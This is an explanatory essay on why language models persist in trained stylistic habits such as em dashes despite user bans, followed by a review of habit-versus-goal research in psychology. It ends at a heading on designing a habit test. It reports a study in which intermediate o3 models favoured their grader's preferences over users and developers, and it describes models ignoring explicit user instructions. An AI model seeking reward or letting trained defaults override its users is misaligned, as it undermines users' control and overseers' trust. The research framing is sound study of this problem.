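# When Fine-Tuned Stylistic Habits Override Explicit Instructions in Language Models

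## How a language model acquires a style, and what it means to override an instruction

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of text, and then from further training on answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Each model develops a recognisable style, which may include overusing certain phrases or breaking everything into bullet points. A style tendency is a feature of form that a model produces more often than the task requires. Models sometimes keep producing such a feature after users ask them to stop.

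The best-known case concerns the em dash, the long dash used to set off part of a sentence. In an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user describes telling ChatGPT not to use em dashes in any response. ChatGPT confirmed more than once that it had understood and saved the preference, but kept using them in the same conversation. Another user asked ChatGPT to remove the em dash from a selected sentence, and the new sentence also contained one. Someone else recommended a prompt in which ChatGPT plays a student whose professor gives zero marks for a single em dash. The complaint was common enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a fix in November 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* says the chatbot "used to ignore the instruction". According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves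 a New Level of Intelligence*, it would now obey the ban if a user put it in the custom instructions, a settings field whose text applies to every conversation.

### How training puts a style into a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so a person who types one often does so deliberately. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, notes that for a model the em dash is "simply another token".

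Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more varied as it rises. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p.

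Models often use the em dash as a connector where a writer might put a comma or a semicolon, as Drucker (2026) notes in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* Suppose that at some point in a sentence only three tokens are possible: a comma with a logit of 3, an em dash with 2.5 and a full stop with 2. At a temperature of 1, the em dash has a probability of about 31%. If the user bans it and the ban lowers its logit by 2, the probability drops to just under 6%. An essay with a hundred such points would still contain five or six em dashes on average, and the chance that it contains none is about three in a thousand. With top-p set to 0.9, however, the model would never choose the em dash at these points, because the comma and the full stop already cover 94% of the probability. Whether the same model appears to follow the same instruction can therefore depend on a sampling setting that the user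 may never see.

A model's logits are mostly the result of pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a huge corpus, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the real next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues any text in the style of similar texts. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that the tendency to use em dashes starts in pretraining. Training corpora contain a lot of markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type, in which several kinds of dashes mark boundaries. In Freeburg's account, the em dash is what remains of that notation when a model writes ordinary prose. This is still a hypothesis, and Freeburg lists counting the dashes in actual training corpora as future work.

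Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developers collect example answers written by people or other models and train the base model to predict them. This turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. The model also learns the mannerisms in the examples, because they are part of the text it is trained to predict.

The next stage, preference tuning, trains a model towards answers that people or an automatic grader prefer. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Because the score usually applies to a whole answer, training can also reinforce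 features that merely accompany good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If the preferred answers contain more em dashes, training tends to make em dashes more probable too.

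Freeburg thinks evaluators pushed in that direction because many of them are technical people who like tidy, structured prose. That is plausible, but Freeburg offers no ratings to support it, and preference tuning can also push the other way. Freeburg compared a base model with its tuned version in only one family, Meta's Llama, where the base model used a few em dashes and the tuned version used none.

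A better-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature mentions rose under the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs then went back into supervised fine-tuning data, and a later model, GPT-5.5, also mentioned goblins often, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. So the training stages are less separate than a textbook order suggests, and a style rewarded in one setting can turn up in others.

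### Whose instructions count

A finished chatbot receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages come from whoever built the application, and user messages come from the person typing. (Elsewhere, "system prompt" often covers the developer's message as well.) When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, or the later one if their authority is equal. A few root rules override all messages. Guidelines, which include the defaults for tone and style, have the lowest authority, and even an implicit instruction can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

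OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 text of the Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and called the hierarchy of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

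By these rules, a user's ban on em dashes should win easily, because it is an explicit instruction and the habit it opposes is a default of the weakest kind. But the rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces them. System messages and user requests both reach the model as tokens, and training determines how much they influence the logits. When the model uses an em dash despite the ban, a trained default has overridden an instruction, which reverses the intended order. "Overridden" here means that the tendency outweighed the instruction when the program sampled the token, and it doesn't imply a motive.

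### Four faults that look alike

An unwanted em dash can have quite different causes, and someone who has to correct it needs to know which one is at work.

The simplest reason a model uses a stylistic feature is that nobody told it not to. Most published counts of AI mannerisms describe this situation. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Claude Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as human writers do in comparable articles. For that count, analysts at the marketing agency Graphite gave every model the same prompt, which did not ask it to suppress known mannerisms. They therefore measured default rates, meaning how often a feature appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. Default rates can differ a lot between models. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra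 uses far fewer em dashes than people did before ChatGPT, but states what things are not at twelve times the rate of human writers. These default rates don't show whether the models would stop if asked.

The instruction may also have a gap. Freeburg told twelve models to write flowing prose without markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. The formatting almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes. That is hard to call disobedience, because an em dash is ordinary punctuation and the instruction didn't cover it. Even an explicit ban on em dashes, read literally, doesn't cover a double hyphen or the shorter en dash. A model that uses those instead hasn't broken the rule, though the user may feel cheated.

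Sometimes a model breaks an instruction because the instruction was lost or contradicted. A ChatGPT conversation can grow longer than the model can process, and the software then cuts it, favouring the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Model Spec that the user may not know this has happened. A developer's message, invisible to the user, might require a house style full of em dashes, and it would outrank the user's ban on them. Users also contradict themselves, for instance by banning em dashes and then asking the model to imitate an essay full of them. The model may say it has saved a preference, but that assurance is itself generated text. It shows that the instruction was visible when the model wrote the assurance, but not whether it was still visible twenty messages later.

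The remaining case is the overridden instruction, where the feature appears even though the ban was clear, covered that feature, was in the model's context, and did not conflict with any higher-authority instruction. A tester can isolate this fault by starting a fresh conversation with no hidden messages and putting the ban in the same message as the task. Freeburg did this with the words "Do not use em dashes", and GPT-4.1 still produced them at about a third of its unrestricted rate. The rate at which a feature appears under an explicit ban is its residual rate. Comparing it with the default rate shows how much the instruction achieved. The ban reduced GPT-4.1's em dashes considerably, but the user had asked for none. The forum user's story might belong here or might involve a lost instruction. The sentence that came back with its dash is a more convincing example, because the request and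 the dash were side by side.

Only an overridden instruction raises the question of habit. In the other cases the model had no applicable ban to break.

### Three readings of a persistent style

People often call these tendencies habits, and OpenAI writes that its models developed "a strange habit" of mentioning goblins. In psychology, a habit is more narrowly a learned response that its usual context triggers and that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. On this reading, training has paired certain contexts, such as a pause in an explanatory sentence, with the em dash so often that the model now produces the dash in those contexts whether or not anyone wants it. The goblin mentions fit this definition in part, because they were reinforced by reward and continued after the setting in which they were rewarded was gone. But they also spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt,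 which fits slightly less well with the view that a habit belongs to its usual context, unless the context that mattered was broader than the prompt.

A second possibility is a competing goal. The model may have learned what its grader likes and write to please the grader, whatever the user has asked. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. To test for this, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. For example, one set might say that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops (two ways of writing the same operation in code), while the other set reverses the preferences. The more the two copies diverged in the direction of the grader's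 supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking they considered the model.

Copies of intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training often sided with the grader over users or developers, and on average did so more as reinforcement learning went on. The result matters here because for-loops and quotation marks are matters of style. However, these were features of code and the models were unfinished, so the result is only indirect evidence about em dashes in essays. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can act in ways that reliably earn reward without representing reward at all. A model's use of dashes that evaluators liked in training therefore does not prove that it aims to please them.

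On the third reading, the model failed to suppress a likely token, which requires neither a habit nor a goal. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and forbade that answer, as in asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Rana first measured each word's semantic pressure, the probability that the model produces it when no instruction forbids it. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of samples where the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. This can happen even if training never rewarded "Paris" as a habit, because the word is already the likely continuation. Applying the result to punctuation takes some care, because Rana's bans ruled out the correct answer, whereas a writer can nearly always replace an em dash.

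These readings overlap. A well-practised habit would presumably show up as high semantic pressure, so finding high pressure behind an em dash does not decide between habit and failed suppression. The token's history might help distinguish them. A test could compare two punctuation marks that are equally probable before the ban, one because preference tuning rewarded it in thousands of answers and the other because the grammar of the sentence favours it. If failed suppression fully explains the violations, both marks should survive the ban equally often, but if habit also contributes, the rewarded mark should survive more often. On the competing-goal reading, unlike the other two, em dashes should become rarer if the model is persuaded that its grader now dislikes them, even if no user has objected.

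A user's control over a model depends on instructions outweighing trained defaults. Style should be the easy case, since no safety rule protects the em dash and anyone can check compliance by searching for one character. If a model fails an explicit request there, it may also fail requests whose results are harder to inspect. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's own evaluations put overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures combine many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still use a banned punctuation mark. OpenAI also relies on instructions to counter trained habits. GPT-5.5's training started before anyone found the cause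 of its habit of mentioning goblins. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, the company's coding tool, OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt telling the model to leave goblins out.

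## How psychologists tell habits from deliberate acts

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing regardless of what the rat wants. As long as the rat is hungry, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so counting presses can't separate them. A model that uses em dashes when nobody has objected to them poses the same problem. Psychologists tell the two explanations apart by changing what the animal or person wants and checking whether the response stays the same.

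Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on its expected outcome. Such an action requires knowing what it leads to and how much that outcome is worth now. If the outcome loses its worth, a goal-directed action should stop, but a habit should continue because its usual context triggers it directly.

### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson applied this idea in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever removed, the rats ate pellets and were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, they avoided the pellets. A comparison group received the same pellets and injections, but at different times, so these rats still liked the pellets. When both groups got the lever back, it no longer delivered pellets, and the rats that had learned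 to avoid them pressed it less than the comparison group.

Because the lever delivered no pellets during the test, a rat could not learn to stop by pressing, getting a pellet and disliking it. It could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets make it ill. Psychologists call a test without rewards an extinction test, and the whole procedure outcome devaluation. Some later experimenters devalue the food more gently, by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test.

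In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams varied the amount of practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation. Those that had made 500 rewarded presses pressed about as much as the comparison animals, although they too had stopped eating the pellets. Practice seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

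Repetition alone may not determine whether an action becomes a habit. Dickinson argued in *Actions and Habits* (1985) that a response becomes independent of its outcome when the animal no longer experiences a link between how it performs and what it gets. A well-trained rat presses a lever at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what pressing more or less would bring. As evidence, Dickinson cited the finding that even limited training could produce habits if the reward schedule made that link weak from the start. Rats that learn two responses for two different rewards, by contrast, can stay goal-directed even after long training.

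Persistence after devaluation shows that the outcome no longer controls the response, but it doesn't show that the context does. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tried to address this gap. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with both responses earning the same food. After devaluation, the rats still made the matching response to each signal. This is better evidence of a habit than persistence alone, because a restless or confused animal would not keep matching the response to the signal.

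### The slips-of-action test

With people, an experimenter can devalue an outcome just by telling them it has lost its value. The most widely used test of this kind is the slips-of-action test. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) gave a simplified version to 43 people.

In each training trial, an abstract picture, such as a moon, appeared for up to two seconds, and the participant pressed a left or a right key. The correct key earned one point, displayed a coin with a symbol on it and played the sound of a cash register. The wrong key earned no points and played a buzz. The correct key and the coin for each of the four pictures never changed.

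At the start of the test, participants were told that the stock market had crashed. Each of the four blocks began with a screen that showed all four coins for ten seconds, with two of them crossed out. Responding to a picture that led to a crossed-out coin would lose points. The pictures then appeared for one second each, with a one-second gap between them. Participants had to press the usual key for pictures that led to good coins and do nothing for the others. No coins or feedback appeared, so they had to remember which coin each picture led to. Pressing a key for a picture that led to a crossed-out coin counted as a slip. A different pair of coins lost its value in each block, which kept participants from simply learning a new list of forbidden pictures.

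Participants may slip in this test because the picture strongly triggers the key press, but also because they have forgotten the coin or are bad at holding back. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so someone who keeps responding may have stronger habits or weaker goal-directed control. They think weaker goal-directed control fits obsessive-compulsive disorder better. Patients with the disorder keep responding after devaluation more than other people do, but an imaging study linked this to abnormal activity in a brain region that supports goal-directed action and found no difference in the regions that support habit.

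### Two controllers and their rivals

The phrase "regions that support habit" comes from a theory that places two controllers in neighbouring parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In *Lesions of Dorsolateral Striatum Preserve Outcome Expectancy but Disrupt Habit Formation in Instrumental Learning* (2004), Yin, Knowlton and Balleine damaged the outer part of the upper striatum in rats. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation after training that made intact rats habitual. In *The Role of the Dorsomedial Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (2005), Yin, Ostlund and colleagues damaged the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, and the rats kept pressing for devalued food after training that normally leaves pressing goal-directed. The roughly corresponding human regions are the putamen (outer) and the caudate (inner). According to research that de Wit and colleagues review,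 people with stronger connections between the caudate and the front of the brain do better on the slips-of-action test, and people with stronger connections between the putamen and the premotor cortex do worse.

Daw, Niv and Dayan gave the theory a mathematical form in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (2005). They identified goal-directed control with model-based learning, in which the learner keeps a model of what leads to what and works out the value of an action when it is needed. For a single lever press this comes to

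V(press) = Σ_o P(o | press) × U(o)

where P(o | press) is the probability that pressing leads to outcome o, and U(o) is what that outcome is worth now. They identified habit with model-free learning, in which the learner stores one value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after each attempt. In its simplest form, for a reward that arrives at once, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)]

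Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose every press earns a pellet worth 1. After long training, both methods give pressing a value of about 1. Illness then changes the pellet's worth to −1. The model-based value becomes −1 immediately, but the stored value is still 1 because the rat has not yet pressed and received a bad pellet. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven presses that delivered bad pellets would bring the stored value below zero. If the presses delivered nothing (r = 0), it would still be 0.35 after ten. The two values therefore differ for long enough in the extinction test to tell which method controls the rat's pressing.

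Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the system with the more certain estimates controls behaviour. Model-based learning makes good use of limited experience, but its calculations are laborious and introduce errors. Stored values are unreliable at first but become precise with practice, so control shifts towards habit as training continues.

The idea that habits are model-free learning has not held up well in people. Researchers can estimate how much a person relies on model-free and model-based learning from a game of two-stage choices whose rewards keep changing. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that compared these estimates with devaluation tests. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, as the theory predicts, but model-free learning was unrelated to how much people persisted after devaluation. One explanation in *Slips of Action and Sequential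 Decisions* is that the game measures ongoing learning, whereas a habit is what remains when learning has finished.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a more radical change in *Habits Without Values* (2019). In their theory a habit stores no value at all, only a record of what the person has done:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H [c(a) − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the strength of the habit, α_H is its learning rate, and c(a) is 1 for the action just performed and 0 for every other action. The rule does not include reward, which matters only indirectly, because people tend to repeat rewarded actions. An action that someone repeats without reward should therefore become habitual too. Pretraining a language model likewise does not depend on whether anyone liked the text.

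Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, built a habit controller of this kind and fitted it to the choices of 60 people. Participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target on the screen. In half the blocks the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which nobody mentioned to the participants. Now and then two targets appeared and the participant could choose between them. One of them paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and sometimes the practised sequence led to the worse one. The model computed the pull of the sequence from counts. If someone had pressed two particular keys in a row 100 times and followed them with a third key 90 times, the pull towards that third key was 0.9. (The simplest statistical language models predict the next word from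 the same kind of count.)

Wagner and colleagues found that models in which the habit strengthened with repetition explained people's choices better than models in which its strength was constant. Participants also held back the sequence when it led to the worse target and relied on it when it led to the better one. This is hard to reconcile with "a winner-takes-all contest" between two systems, which *Neural dynamics of covert habit activation and control in humans* describes as the field's usual presumption.

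Habits and goals may also work together. Kool (2018) gives the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work, which helps in planning a route home. Balleine and Dezfouli, in *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019), propose that practice joins single actions into chunks, and that the goal-directed system then selects a chunk as a whole. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) illustrates this with a regular tea drinker who decides to make tea and then carries out the steps with teabag, water and cup automatically. On this view, a person can deliberately choose a routine and still perform a step in it that no longer serves any purpose.

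### Five failed attempts to train a habit

In all these theories, practice strengthens habits, but for different reasons. By 2018, only one experiment had used outcome devaluation to show this in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported it in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (2009). They had people press keys for sweets or corn chips in a brain scanner. Sixteen participants trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

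Between 2011 and 2016, De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect of practice in five experiments with 304 participants in total. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if practice changed people's sensitivity to devaluation with how probable they are if it did not. A factor of 4 against an effect means the data were four times as probable if practice made no difference.

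| Experiment | People | Task | Practice compared | Bayes factor for an effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 against |
| 1B | 72 | Press a foot pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 1.4 in favour |
| 2 | 43 | Slips-of-action test | 32 or 160 trials per picture | 4.0 against |
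| 3A | 64 | Press keys for sweets or corn chips | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 against |
| 3B | 51 | Press keys for sweets or popcorn | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 against |

In the shock experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that this wrist was now safe. Responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74%, and responses to the other cue by 2%. Only the noise experiment showed a possible effect, but the pattern fit poorly with habit formation, because the people with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but without the scanner.

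Some participants in every experiment kept responding for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack experiments, so these results don't show that people lack habits. But de Wit and colleagues could not increase this persistence by adding practice. Three days of training may be too short; they cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average. They also suggest that the noise and stress of Tricomi's scanner may have weakened goal-directed control and allowed habits to drive responses. In experiment 3B, participants who had trained for three days were more likely to agree that they pressed "without having to consciously remember to", although their pressing was no less flexible.

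### Changing the response and limiting the time

Hardwick and colleagues suggested in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019) that people in such experiments do form habits but have time to correct them. In their view, a cue makes the brain prepare the practised response without necessarily carrying it out. If a better response is ready soon enough, it replaces the habitual one, and an observer sees no sign of the habit.

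To test this, they used response remapping, which changes the correct response to a familiar cue and counts how often people return to the old one. Twenty-two participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar letters. Each person went through two conditions with different letters. In one, they practised for 4,000 trials over four days. In the other, they stopped as soon as they could answer reliably, after about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the letters. When participants could take their time, they learned the new arrangement in about 40 trials in both conditions, so four days of practice seemed to have left no habit.

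The next task controlled how long participants had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, participants could only guess. With about 300 to 600 milliseconds, they could give an informed answer, but after four days of practice they often pressed the old key. They made this error 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice.

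In the original data, giving people more time removed most of the intrusions, but not all of them. With 600 to 900 milliseconds to prepare, the difference between the groups was still 7 points, and even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, people made more of the old responses after four days of practice than after minimal practice. Later papers often say instead that the effect disappears when people have more time. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023), for example, Frölich and colleagues report no difference between the groups above 600 milliseconds.

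Hardwick and the co-authors explained the pattern as a race. The old response becomes ready at time T_A and the new one, on average later, at time T_B. Both times vary from trial to trial. If the person has to act at time t, then, leaving guesses and lapses aside,

P(old response at t) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds on average and the new one after 500, with standard deviations of 50 and 100. A person who must act at 400 milliseconds will give the old response 71% of the time, but a person who can wait until 700 will give it only 2% of the time. If further practice reduces the old response's average to 300 milliseconds, its frequency at a deadline of 350 milliseconds rises from 47% to 79%, although the new response has not changed.

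That is close to what happened when 14 other people practised for 20 days over four weeks, completing 20,000 trials. Under tight deadlines, they pressed the old key more often than the four-day group did, by about 10 points in the earliest window, but no more often when they had longer. The model predicted this increase from faster preparation alone. More practice might therefore make people press the old key more often under time pressure without making the habit harder to override. The 20-day group did need more trials to learn the new arrangement at their own pace, 76 on average, but they also tended to answer quickly when they didn't need to, at the speed that had worked in practice.

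### Where the two tests disagree

Unlike de Wit's experiment, Hardwick's limited preparation time. It also asked people to replace a response, whereas outcome devaluation asks them to withhold one. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same training and deadlines and varied only the test.

Participants played a character called Sam, who contacted four organisations either by phone or by bicycle. The right choice earned points and a picture of a face or a landscape. Each person completed 1,440 training trials over six sessions. Then 29 people took a devaluation test, in which Sam was now bored with either faces or landscapes and participants had to stop contacting the organisations that led to those pictures. Another 28 people took a remapping test, in which two of the organisations now had to be contacted the other way. In both tests,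 participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

In the remapping test, old responses fell by 28 percentage points from the shortest preparation times to the longest. In the devaluation test, responses for the unwanted outcome rose slightly as people got more time, which is the opposite of what a fast habit and a slow goal should produce. Much of the rise came from two participants who seemed to have done the reverse of what the instructions asked. People under time pressure also tended not to respond at all, even when they should have, and this can hide a habit. Rafei and colleagues corrected for it with an index:

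Habit index = 1 − (P[press | valued] − P[press | devalued])

A person who always presses for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one scores 0, and one who ignores the difference scores 1. With this correction and a similar one for remapping, both tests showed less habit when people had more time to prepare. From the shortest to the longest preparation times, the index fell from about 0.50 to 0.10 in remapping, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in devaluation.

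So time pressure alone does not make devaluation a sensitive test of habit. One weakness of the comparison, though, is that different people took the two tests. It also had no group with minimal practice, so some of the early errors may have been ordinary mistakes rather than products of training. There were only two possible responses, so any wrong choice on a remapped trial was the old response.

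Rafei and colleagues also found that many participants had forgotten which organisation led to which picture. Correct answers fell from 93% in the first session to 79% before the test, and people who knew less tended to look more habitual. Someone who has forgotten that an organisation leads to landscapes can't be expected to avoid it when landscapes lose their value. A refresher brought everyone's answers up to standard before the test, but it did not check whether people accepted that the outcome was now worthless.

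*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) examines this second possibility. It starts from two attempts to repeat Tricomi's snack experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, which again found no effect of practice. Both teams concluded that most participants had formed habits after a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps because they planned to eat it later or had stopped eating before they were full.

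Their own experiment replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that were worth real money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three days, then announced that one of the two treasures would now cost money. Longer training again did not reliably change how much people cut their responses for the devalued treasure. A statistical analysis sorted the participants into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 still adjusted somewhat. Strong adjusters were more common after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), which would be odd if practice were building habits. Participants who adjusted less also rated the devalued treasure as more pleasant.

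The same relation appeared when the team reanalysed the data from the two snack studies, so at least some of what looked like habit was probably people pursuing something they still wanted. How much is less clear, because the correlations between the success of the devaluation and the change in behaviour were 0.32 in the new experiment and 0.20 and 0.28 in the older ones, which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. Money and snacks also differ in more ways than how easily they lose their value, and no group in the new experiment went through the old procedure for comparison. Still, researchers should check that the outcome has lost its value for each individual before calling a response a habit.

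### Slips outside the laboratory

Some psychologists studied everyday mistakes to work out what kind of control would produce them. In an action slip, a person intends the right act but does something else, such as driving to the office when they meant to go to the shop. Driving to the shop as intended on a day when it is closed is a different kind of error, because the plan itself was faulty.

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Norman sorted slips by where the action goes wrong. The intention may be too vague, as when a person throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which is also an open container. A schema is the stored pattern for a familiar sequence of acts. The wrong schema may become active, or the right one may fade, as when a person enters a room and forgets why. A correct schema may run at the wrong moment, as when a speaker swaps the first sounds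 of two words.

Capture errors are among the errors caused by wrongly active schemas. A more practised routine takes over from a similar but less practised one, usually where the two overlap. One of Norman's examples is a person who was counting pages at a copying machine and, having recently played a lot of cards, continued after ten with "jack, queen, king". The person's intention to count pages was correct, and they could have stated it at any time. This at least outwardly resembles the behaviour of the forum user's ChatGPT, which confirmed the ban on em dashes but kept using them.

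Reason collected slips more systematically in *Actions Not as Planned* (1979), for which 35 volunteers kept diaries for two weeks and recorded 433 slips. The largest group, about 40%, were failures of memory, such as repeating a step already done or losing track of the plan. Reason found that slips occurred mainly in well-practised activities, while people were thinking about something else. That fits the idea that habits take over when people aren't paying attention, but the diaries can't show that practice makes slips more likely, because people spend much of the day on familiar activities and the volunteers did not record how often those activities went well. The volunteers could also record only the slips they noticed.

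In *Attention to Action* (1986), Norman and Shallice proposed that familiar cues activate schemas, which inhibit one another until one becomes active enough to run. This process, called contention scheduling, can handle most routine behaviour without attention. A supervisory attentional system intervenes when the routine choice would be wrong, for example when a person has to overcome a strong habit. It can influence actions only by increasing or decreasing the activation of schemas, so a well-practised schema can still win if supervision is weak or comes too late. The theory also accounts for why some patients with damage to the front of the brain pick up and use whatever objects are in front of them, without any reason to.

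Botvinick and Plaut showed that slips do not require this division of labour. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), they trained a single recurrent neural network, whose internal state at each step feeds into the next, to make coffee and tea in a simulated kitchen. At each step, the network received a description of the objects it was looking at and holding, and it learned to produce the next action. It had no schemas, supervisor or separate store of habits.

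Both routines included adding sugar. After that step the surroundings looked much the same, and only the network's internal state showed which drink it was making. When Botvinick and Plaut added a little random noise to that state, the network sometimes put cream into the tea, as if it had slipped into making coffee. Such errors became more common when the network had practised coffee more often than tea. Cooper and Shallice objected in *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006) that a theory needs explicit goals to explain how flexibly people can rearrange a routine or substitute one object for another. That is a reasonable objection to the network as a theory of human action, but a single network trained only to produce the next step still made recognisable capture errors. So if a language model uses em dashes after being told not to, that isn't evidence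 of a separate habit system inside it.

### Three predictions

An intrusion here is a trained response that appears after the goal or the instruction has changed. If a persistent style tendency behaves like a habit, it should produce intrusions under the same conditions as human habits do.

More practice should lead to more intrusions. This happened with Adams's rats and Hardwick's participants, but not with de Wit's or Vázquez-Millán's participants. In people, the prediction has held best when the test requires a different response and gives them little time to find it. More intrusions do not necessarily mean a stronger habit, because practice also makes responses faster, and speed alone can produce extra intrusions. The theories also disagree about what should count as practice. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig count repetition; Daw, Niv and Dayan count a history of reward; and Dickinson would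 also ask whether the learner could still notice the consequences of doing something else.

Intrusions should also increase when people have less time to prepare. Response-remapping experiments in people strongly support this prediction, but outcome-devaluation experiments support it only weakly. The prediction helps distinguish habits from misunderstandings. A habit should intrude less often as preparation time grows, because the deliberate response has time to override it, whereas a person who never took in the new goal will keep making the old response. Rafei and colleagues saw this in a few participants, who responded for the unwanted outcome at every preparation time.

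Finally, familiar cues should bring out more intrusions than unfamiliar ones. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence from several fields that settings, times of day and preceding actions can trigger habits without any active goal. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but habit strength did not predict how much people ate in a meeting room. A real preference for stale popcorn should have shown up in both places. The experimenters had to rely on self-reports of habit strength, so the contrast between the rooms is more convincing than the measure of habit. By the same reasoning, a style tendency that persisted despite a ban equally often in every kind of text would fit the habit account poorly.

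## Designing a habit test for a language model

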